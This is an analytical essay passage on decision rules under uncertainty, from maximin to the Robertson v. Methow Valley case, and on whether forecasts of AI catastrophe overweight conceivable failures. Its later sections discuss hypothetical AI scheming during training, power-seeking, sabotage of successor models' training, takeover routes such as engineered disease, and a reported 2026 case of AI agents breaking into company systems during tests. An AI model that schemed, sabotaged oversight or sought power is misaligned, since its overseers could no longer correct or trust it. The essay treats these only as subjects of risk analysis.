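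Insurance prices are better evidence than the bathtub comparison, but they have a similar weakness. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the annual chance of an attack on such a property below one in 30,000. They ask why the government can't estimate the risk too, if companies will bet their own money on their estimates. But the federal government had agreed after 2001 to share insurers' losses from terrorism, so taxpayers bore part of the risk.

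The bathtub comparison is a sensible reply to someone who is afraid to visit a shopping mall, but it is a bad way to set a security budget. The break-even calculation is much less vulnerable to these objections because it includes attacks of every size and accounts for what would happen without the spending.

### Maximin

Some people think break-even calculations are pointless when the probabilities are unknown. Under the maximin rule, which doesn't require probabilities, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

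The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12.

| | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
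|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. Hansson accepts this answer because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Minimax regret, a rival rule that also ignores probabilities, compares the most you could lose by choosing one option instead of the other. You lose 5 if you add the chemical needlessly and 7 if you wrongly do nothing, so the minimax regret choice is to add it.

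The problem is easy if we know the probabilities. The chemical always costs 5, and it saves 12 if it is the only thing that can save the lake, so it is worth adding if the chance of that is above 5/12, or about 42%. Someone following maximin would let the lake die even if the scientists were 95% sure that the chemical would save it.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which she could take only by flying there. Because the plane might crash, under maximin she would have to take the dull job, and by the same reasoning she could hardly cross a street.

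Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it would follow maximin. Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, including those in which people have no good basis for probabilities, and never recommended it for choosing jobs. Harsanyi's traveler knows that crashes are extremely rare, so his example shows that maximin is foolish when people have good probabilities, but it is less useful for deciding what to do without them.

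Some economists deny that people ever lack probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein replies that we could infer probabilities the same way from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers. He is right that acting on a probability doesn't make it reliable. But he also concedes that complete uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, and that officials can often say something like "above 1% but below 5%". An official who knows that much can usually do better than maximin.

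Aversion to ambiguity and avoidance of risk are different reasons to give the worst case extra weight, according to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. An engineer who is averse to ambiguity and knows only that the chance of a flood is between 0.5% and 5% may decide as if it were 5%. An engineer who avoids risk may be sure that the chance is 0.5% and still care more about the flood than its expected loss would justify. Better data might change the first engineer's decision but not the second's, so it is worth asking someone who favors the worst case which reason they have.

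### When maximin makes sense

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when maximin is reasonable. He began with a choice between two options. The first will either give you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should obviously take the second option.

Gardiner adopted Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. Nobody has reliable probabilities, the people choosing care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes. The example meets all three, because another $50 is worth little to someone who might be shot. Hansson's lake example does not meet the second, because saving the lake matters a great deal.

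Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. Without this condition, anyone could justify forbidding anything by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. But the condition depends on a judgment of probability, because if we can dismiss a threat as unrealistic, we must already think it very unlikely, as Sunstein points out. This weakens the claim that maximin works without probabilities. It doesn't make the rule useless, because a person can know that a threat isn't absurd without knowing whether its chance is 1% or 30%.

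Sunstein also considers the objection that these conditions make the rule trivial, because we should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if doing so costs almost nothing, and serious disputes are about expensive precautions. Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein answers that spending whatever it takes to remove the worst case would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. Steigleder and colleagues add that Rawls imagined one person choosing between two clearly defined options, whereas climate policy involves billions of people and options that nobody has fully worked out.

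I find these objections persuasive against using maximin to choose a whole climate policy. Strong climate action may well pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, so the objections don't undermine it. The rule isn't entirely trivial either. People sometimes take a terrible risk for a small gain because they can't prove the danger is real, and Gardiner's conditions explain why that is a mistake.

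Maximin doesn't help when both options could end in equally bad catastrophes. If doing nothing might destroy a city and so might the precaution, the choice has to depend on something else, usually which option is more likely to destroy it.

Maximin can also forbid too much. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring annual net benefits of up to $2 billion, but in the worst case it would lose $10 million. Officials following maximin would ban it. If those are the only two outcomes, allowing it is better unless the bad one is more than 99.5% likely. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly even when they can't estimate a probability.

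### Catastrophes that people neglect

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

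The first two grounds are reasons to take expected loss more seriously. An official may dismiss a 0.1% chance of an enormous loss because 0.1% sounds negligible. She may also postpone a precaution that easily passes the test because the disaster will probably happen after she has left office. Only the third ground calls for a different rule, and Sunstein's later doubts about maximin suggest that such a rule should apply to few cases.

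He wrote about neglect again in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which The New Republic published after Hurricane Sandy struck the American East Coast in 2012. The article describes people who ignored official warnings because they thought they would be fine, remembered earlier false alarms or hated thinking about disaster. He believes that false alarms misled some residents of New Orleans before Katrina. Such complacency can also spread among friends and neighbors. Telling these people that worst-case thinking distorts judgment would have been bad advice, because they needed to think about the worst case more.

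His remedy is to remind people of cases in which things did go wrong and to focus their attention on the worst outcome. This should get them to act, but partly by making them stop thinking about probability, which is the fault he criticizes elsewhere. An official who has already worked out that evacuation is worthwhile can defend doing this the day before a hurricane, but it is much harder to defend in an argument about whether a precaution is worthwhile.

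### When American law required a worst case

For eight years, American environmental rules required worst-case analysis. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a statement of the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw these statements, issued a rule that applied when an agency could not obtain important information, or could obtain it only at an exorbitant cost. The agency then had to analyze the worst case and indicate "the probability or improbability of its occurrence". One statement on a proposed oil port considered what would happen if a tanker lost its whole cargo.

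The rule therefore required agencies to estimate how likely the worst case was, not to treat it as certain. But it applied in the situations where they had the least evidence for an estimate.

The council withdrew the requirement in 1986. Critics had told it that an agency can always make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council also complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful, and that highly speculative harms were getting too much attention.

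The new rule required agencies to summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects with methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to describe severe consequences, even if they were unlikely.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court because the Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort with 16 lifts on Sandy Butte, a mountain above the Methow Valley in Washington State. The state's game department feared that development would cut the valley's mule deer herd by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15%. A federal appeals court ruled that if the service could not make a reasoned estimate, it had to analyze the worst case. The court knew that the council had withdrawn the rule, but thought the rule had only codified earlier court decisions.

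In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, earlier decisions had required agencies to discuss uncertain harms but not to analyze the worst case. The justices thought the council had good reasons for the change. They did not say that the old rule had been unlawful, or that worst cases are never worth studying. They also stressed that the Act controls how an agency informs itself, not what it decides, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected every deer to disappear.

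The case is a poor test of whether worst-case analysis is useful. The Forest Service's study already summarized the state's more pessimistic view, so readers knew that the herd might be halved. The resort also never opened. Its backers gave up in 1995 after running into financial and logistical trouble, according to HistoryLink.

The Exxon Valdez spill strengthened the case for requiring worst-case analysis. On 24 March 1989, while the justices were preparing their opinion, the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, overwhelming the people trying to contain it and clean it up. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a law journal article, calls the timing ironic. An agency required to consider the worst case can't leave out such a disaster just because it lacks data. One spill doesn't prove that the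 old rule would have led to better preparations, but it does show why someone should ask whether the available equipment would be adequate.

The complaint that a worst case has no limit is also weaker for tankers than for most things, because a tanker can't spill more oil than it carries. The worst that could follow from a new pesticide has no such clear limit, so the council's demand for credible evidence makes more sense there. That demand serves the same purpose as Gardiner's demand for realistic threats and has a similar drawback. Scientists may have published little about a new danger, and an agency could mistake the lack of research for evidence of safety.

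### Choosing a rule

Minimizing expected loss should be the usual rule, because most precautions are expensive and people usually know something about the probabilities. The probability estimate only needs to be good enough to tell whether it is above or below the break-even probability. Someone who wants to use maximin instead should be able to show that Gardiner's conditions hold, especially that choosing the safe option means giving up little.

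A city can combine expected loss with a worst-case design requirement. It can first use expected loss to decide whether protection against a Category 5 hurricane is worth the money and, if it is, require its engineers to build levees that can withstand one.

| Rule | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | People can estimate the probability well enough to compare it with the break-even point, and the precaution has serious costs or risks of its own. | A city builds a $1 billion barrier that would halve the risk of a $100 billion flood if it thinks the chance of the flood is above 2%. |
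| Maximin | Nobody has a reliable probability for a realistic threat, the safe option gives up little, and only the other option could end unacceptably. | A hiker with plenty of food finds a mushroom she can't identify and leaves it alone. |
| Worst-case design requirement | An adversary or harsh conditions may test the system, the designer can say what the worst conditions are, and meeting them is possible at an acceptable price. | A cryptographer designs a code on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. |

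## Judge whether forecasts of AI catastrophe overweight conceivable failures

Some of the most pessimistic forecasts about artificial intelligence come from people who think like computer security specialists. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that people should design powerful AI systems with the caution good security specialists bring to an operating system. He also thinks that powerful AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but this does not follow from the first claim.

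He set out the first in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security specialist. The specialist imagines a computer that takes in one kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, the chance that a random input does so is

10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300.

Testing the system on a billion random inputs a second would not reveal a failure before the end of the universe. Someone who understands it may still find an input that makes it fail, so years of trouble-free use are poor evidence that a deliberate search would find nothing.

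Yudkowsky then separates the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. If she fears that a thief will read the file of passwords, she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere, and perhaps hides six more keys. This helps little, because a thief who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read the others. A better programmer stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't easily turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file can still guess weak passwords, but the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody will read it.

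Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI. He once suggested measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. Someone answered that such a fast jump seemed unlikely. He replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which would make it safe however fast it improved. Similarly, it should use only methods its operators have approved, rather than any method they haven't thought to forbid.

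This is a design requirement, like a cryptographer's assumption that someone is eavesdropping, and it doesn't depend on the jump being likely. The designer can ignore the forecast if the pause delays a programmer by a few hours, but she has to consider how likely the jump is if the pause gives a less careful competitor a year's lead.

### From a design rule to a forecast

A sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, does contain a forecast. A company is building drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its chief has no plan for security. The specialist puts the odds against the drones being secure at a million to one. Polite advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which would raise the chance of success only from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

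The specialist's pessimism comes from facts about the company, not the number of ways a drone can fail. The project is new, nobody has worked out good practices for it, its leader doesn't worry about strange failures, and secure software takes longer to write. Those are reasonable grounds for a forecast. But the million-to-one figure is invented for a piece of fiction, and Yudkowsky gives no count of how often such projects succeed. PayPal is an awkward case for him, since it started without expecting fraud to be a major problem and later succeeded largely by getting good at fighting it. He could answer that PayPal could lose money, learn and try again, whereas people may get only one try with an AI capable of taking over. That may be true, but it is an extra premise that needs its own evidence.

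In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. The title is conditional, so someone could believe it and still expect to survive because nobody builds such a thing. Even granting that somebody does, getting from "this could fail" to "everyone dies" takes at least these premises:

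- The AI pursues goals persistently, in many different situations.
- Training gives it goals that its developers did not intend.
- The developers don't notice this, or can't fix it, before the AI becomes too powerful to correct.
- Its goals give it a reason to take power from people.
- It succeeds, and nobody can reverse the result.
- It kills people instead of leaving them alive but powerless.

If each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is 53%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99% for each premise. The security argument mainly supports the third premise, because developers who test an AI in ordinary situations may miss a rare and strange failure. It gives much less reason to expect the AI to have any particular goal.

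The fourth premise comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips would both do better with more computers. This is plausible, but most people would find a stolen million dollars useful and very few rob banks, because they have scruples and would probably get caught. The premise therefore depends on an AI having no such scruples and a good chance of getting away with it.

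Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence, but that it relies on vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. They are hardly neutral, since critics had told them that their own work would destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for an actual hostile superintelligence. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who is nearly certain, though someone who put the risk at 10% would need much less evidence.

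### Whether training is like an attacker

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that comparing AI safety with computer security is misleading. In security, a defense that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He argues that training has no such adversary, so a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time won't be defeated in this way. Users do look for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, but the chatbot itself doesn't.

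Pope adds that neural networks tolerate changes that would wreck most other systems. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a network and lose little performance, whereas a computer would stop working if someone swapped its processor and hard drive. They can also train copies of a model on two different tasks, add both sets of changes to the original, and get a model that does both. He concludes that people whose instincts come from cryptography or rocketry will expect alignment to be more fragile than it is.

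Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in MIRI's dialogue, where the specialist says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Training searches for whatever scores well, without any intent to harm. If the people grading an AI can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training will tend to produce convincing wrong ones. This is a good reason to expect training to exploit flaws in the grading, but it doesn't show that training searches for power-seeking networks. When nothing is searching for a failure, its likelihood depends on how common it is.

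Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says that it couldn't retroactively sabotage the training that might have prevented its misalignment. That is true of the first such AI. But if developers use one AI to train or check the next, a misaligned one could sabotage its successor's training or the checks on it.

His 99% also needs a closer look. Suppose developers build 100 powerful systems, each with an independent 99% chance of having good values. The chance that at least one of them turns out badly is

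1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Pope says his method is close to a solution. Whether he is right depends on whether the other systems and their owners can keep a single bad system from taking over.

The two also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky points out that evolution shaped people to want honey and cooked gazelle, and that they now like ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved. An AI might likewise end up wanting something its developers never had in mind. Pope replies that evolution selected genes, which build a brain that then learns what it likes. People come to love ice cream because eating it rewards them. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope's account of ice cream is better, but he admits that his advice is hard to follow because developers often don't know exactly what their reward systems reward. Yudkowsky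 could therefore accept Pope's account and still be very worried.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could want something other than what its developers trained it to want because there are many ways to perform well in training. People often turn this into a counting argument that far more possible goals are bad than good, so an AI will probably end up with a bad one.

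*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a version of the counting argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal might give an AI a reason to scheme, while sincere good behavior requires fairly specific goals, so there are "more" possible schemers and training should usually produce one.

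They reply that by the same reasoning neural networks could never learn to add. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to answer all of them while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. If training picked one of these ways at random, the network would almost certainly get most of the other sums wrong. But such networks do learn to add numbers they weren't trained on.

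The useless networks can exist in practice. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by deliberately training networks to fail on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training somehow avoids such networks, even though many are close neighbors of the good ones it finds.

The counting argument assumes that each possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to favor one, but its result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through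 it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole circle. The right answer depends on how the line was drawn. Similarly, nobody can say what share of AIs would be dangerous without knowing how training selects them.

There are two good replies to Belrose and Pope. First, a schemer would also get the sums right, on old and new questions alike, so the success of ordinary networks shows that training favors some kinds of network over others, but not that it disfavors schemers. Second, networks that memorized their examples and learned nothing general used to be a serious problem that engineers had to find ways to avoid, so it wasn't foolish to worry about it beforehand.

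A reader of the later post replied, third, that under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, only a tiny share are AIs that care about people. The response he got compared this to evolution, which produces legs easily even though hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. We can infer little from the size of the share until we know what the selection process favors.

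The title's claim of "no evidence" still goes too far. If developers don't know which goals their methods favor, the variety of possible goals is a reason not to assume they will get the one they wanted. The later post takes a similar position, and gives a counting argument less weight the further the argument is from how people actually train these systems. Counting gives enough reason to test for scheming but not to forecast 95%, and anyone whose forecast depends mainly on the count should lower it a good deal.

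### Carlsmith's six steps

A more careful way to forecast catastrophe from possible failures is to assign a probability to each premise of the argument. Carlsmith (2021) did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Running total |
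|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a misaligned version that still looks worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
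| They permanently take power from nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5.1% to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five numbers by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the original estimate. He had called that figure "highly-unstable", and it is safer to read it as "several percent" than as 5.1%.

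Carlsmith takes the possibility of an adversarial AI as seriously as Yudkowsky does. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but a power-seeking AI would also be trying to defeat the people containing it. Yet he gives such systems only a 40% chance of taking over even after they have done a trillion dollars of damage, because he thinks people might contain the early failures and then respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. He may still overweight conceivable failures, but he does account for the fact that several things have to go wrong.

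Soares thinks the method makes the answer much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they choose a middling number for every step. With 50% at each step, a three-step argument gives 12.5% and a six-step argument gives 1.6%, even for the same event. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy and suspects he commits it himself. His own numbers gave 77% for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% for the six-step version.

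He also shows how the method can give a frightening answer. Suppose people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community is competent. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. Then

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%,

which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. In his reply, Carlsmith points out that survival doesn't require all three. People might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might manage it. He also says that some claims really do have many parts, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The analyst has to work out how many separate things must happen, and neither side can settle that by choosing which outcome gets the long list.

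Carlsmith is right about this, but Soares has found a real danger. A forecaster can easily check for it by estimating two neighboring steps as one and seeing whether the answer changes. Carlsmith's probabilities for his fourth and fifth steps multiply to 26%. If someone had asked him directly how likely misaligned AI was to do enormous damage and go on to take over, he might have said 50%, which would have made his total about 10%. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth step because the two outcomes seemed more closely linked than he had allowed.

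Much of the remaining gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about history and politics rather than arithmetic. Soares expects people to ignore any early disaster, because Covid-19 didn't lead them to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but he points out that people reacted strongly to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. Someone could take either side without habitually imagining the worst.

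Other readers argued for both higher and lower estimates. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues, much as Soares does, that Carlsmith may have led himself and his reviewers to estimates that were too low by asking how a catastrophe would happen instead of how people would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, arrived at about 1.6% and stressed that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. The second claim can mislead. If there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the average, which is the figure needed to calculate an expected loss, is 20.6%.

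### When someone refutes a route

Forecasters often illustrate an AI takeover with a particular story, and critics often attack the story. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has an ending in which AI wipes out humanity with engineered diseases. That July Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that in the scenario the AI's ability to attack grows enormously while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He thought that people with advanced technology could filter air, detect infections early and protect their computers far better than they do now. The natural reply is that an AI that couldn't use a disease would use something else.

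Carlsmith and Soares had much the same argument in their exchange about the 2021 report. Carlsmith said he found it harder to describe how a takeover would happen without advanced biology, nanotechnology or unlimited hacking ability, although the biggest danger might be something nobody has thought of. Soares thought the known routes were easily enough for a takeover.

Whether refuting one route should lower the total depends on how many others would work. Removing route A lowers the total by

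P(A or B) − P(B) = P(A and not B),

where B stands for all the other routes. Suppose an AI that wants to take over has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%. If Buterin closes one completely, it falls to 75%. He has removed a third of the routes and only a seventh of the risk, because the AI can try the others. If the other two routes had only a 5% chance each, closing the first would cut the total from about 55% to about 10%.

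Critics of *AI 2027* therefore can't dismiss the whole danger by finding a flaw in one story. The flaw should still lower defenders' estimates, unless they think the other routes are certain to lead to catastrophe. Defenders can't count a convincing story as evidence for the forecast if they wouldn't count its failure as evidence against it. For example, a forecaster who would raise her estimate after reading a plausible account of an engineered plague should lower it when somebody shows that the plague could be stopped.

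Better defenses may also close several routes at once. If people protect their computers well, an AI will find it harder to steal money, copy itself and take over a laboratory. When routes share a weakness, they are not independent, and Buterin's argument lowers the estimated risk by more than the first calculation suggests.

### What forecasting panels estimated

Panels of forecasters can serve as a check on the estimates of individuals who have spent years on the problem. The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) took part between June and October 2022. They made estimates, tried to persuade each other and then revised their numbers.

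*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few forecasters changed their minds, although they were paid for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

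The forecasters gave these figures before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are out of date. Christiano's recent estimate of about 10% for a takeover within a year is much higher than either median for the whole century, but a takeover need not mean extinction, and he is one person rather than a panel. More recently, the institute has studied narrower risks, such as AI helping people to make biological weapons or attack computers. Superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed on these risks so far, though some of the work on computer attacks was unpublished when the institute described it.

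The AI experts' higher median in 2022 might reflect knowledge that the superforecasters lacked. It might also reflect who took part, because the experts seem to have included disproportionately many people from effective altruism, a movement that worries a great deal about extinction. Surveys of AI researchers have a similar weakness. Only 17% of those invited to a 2022 survey responded, and worried researchers were probably more willing to reply.

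The wording of a question can affect estimates more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, a 750,000-fold difference. The formats differed both in whether people answered with percentages or odds and in the examples of other probabilities they saw before answering, so we can't tell which change mattered more. But the gap shows that most people have no settled number in mind, so a headline figure for the public's estimate may reflect little more than the survey's design. Experts may be less suggestible, but that would need to be tested separately.

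### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of extinction by AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" and conclude that no government should base policy on them. A forecaster can defend a probability with records of similar events, as an insurer does, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids: they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate the probability of large ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, so they rely only on their own judgment.

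Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't justify trusting these forecasts. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She would report a one-in-a-million danger as 1%, which is the error that Schneier fears. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million using a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

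They go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". An examiner could test for it by asking a forecaster only about rare events. If she correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens, so that result would suggest she overestimates rare events. This wouldn't prove her wrong about AI, but it would be a good reason to trust her less.

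Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They don't weigh reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. But they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. One of their readers replied that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify a restriction, it is hard to see how anyone can know that the restriction would raise it.

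Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends numerical forecasts as better than words such as "negligible". She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and describes its users' forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. They put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers published confident articles arguing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, and the forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from.

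Her other example is more useful, partly because it contains a mistake. She imagines somebody who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack, made with AI, that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But then the risk today must be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times the number she started with. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had just said "very unlikely".

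Governments can also use rough numbers without putting much trust in them. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. A testing program that costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth funding if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A pause in development that costs $1 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only above 2%. Both medians from 2022 are high enough to justify the testing program, so a government can fund it without deciding whom to believe. Only the AI experts' median would justify the pause, so the disagreement and the poor quality of the evidence matter for that decision.

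Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible when such policies exist, but it is too strict as a rule, because nobody following it would buy fire insurance. Their objection to treating extinction as an almost infinite loss is stronger. In the example, raising the loss from $100 trillion to $100,000 trillion would lower the break-even probability for the pause to 0.002%. With a large enough loss, any probability above zero would justify any precaution, so the probability estimate would no longer affect the decision.

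### Whether security training raises the estimates

None of these studies compared people with security training to people without it. The 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, and the test of answer formats sampled the general public. Yudkowsky admires the security mindset and is extremely pessimistic, but one person's views can't establish that the mindset caused the pessimism. He may have adopted the mindset because he already believed that AI was dangerous.

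Years of security work might well lead a specialist to overestimate how often flaws matter. She may lose her reputation if she dismisses a flaw that later matters, but if she lists one that never causes trouble, people soon forget. If security work greatly inflated people's estimates, though, one would expect specialists in computer attacks to give higher estimates than superforecasters do, and the institute's recent work suggests that the two groups mostly agree. This is weak evidence against a large effect, since the superforecasters' estimates could be too high as well.

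Researchers could test Schneier's psychological claim directly in a security course like Kohno's at the University of Washington. Before and after the course, they could ask its students, and students on another computing course, to estimate the chances of several hundred rare events in the coming year. If the security students' estimates rose by more, and the events turned out to be no more common than those students had first estimated, that would be some evidence for the claim.

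## Compare the imagined AI failures with the record

Some AI failures that researchers imagined years ago have now happened, so readers can judge new warnings partly by how the old ones turned out. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into real companies' systems during tests. These incidents are strong evidence against dismissing such behavior as science fiction. But someone who imagines two hundred disasters will probably be right about a few, so a fair assessment must also count the ones that haven't happened.

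### How to score old warnings

The scorer should compile her list of warnings from dated documents and finalize it before she checks what happened. If she starts from a news event and searches backwards, she will nearly always find somebody who predicted it. Suppose a writer published 100 warnings in 2015 and five came true. Quoting only those five would make the writer look prescient, but the success rate was 5%. That rate matches the forecasts if the writer gave each warning a 5% chance, but it shows severe overconfidence if the writer gave each one 90%.

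The scorer also has to decide what would count as a warning coming true, and by what date, because a warning without a deadline can never be proven wrong. She should leave out design requirements, such as Yudkowsky's demand that an AI system be safe however fast it improves.

For each hit, she should record the conditions and the number of trials. One failure in ten ordinary uses is much more worrying than one in a million tests with the safeguards off. She should also score reassurances the same way, because saying that something won't happen is a forecast too.

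### What the agents did

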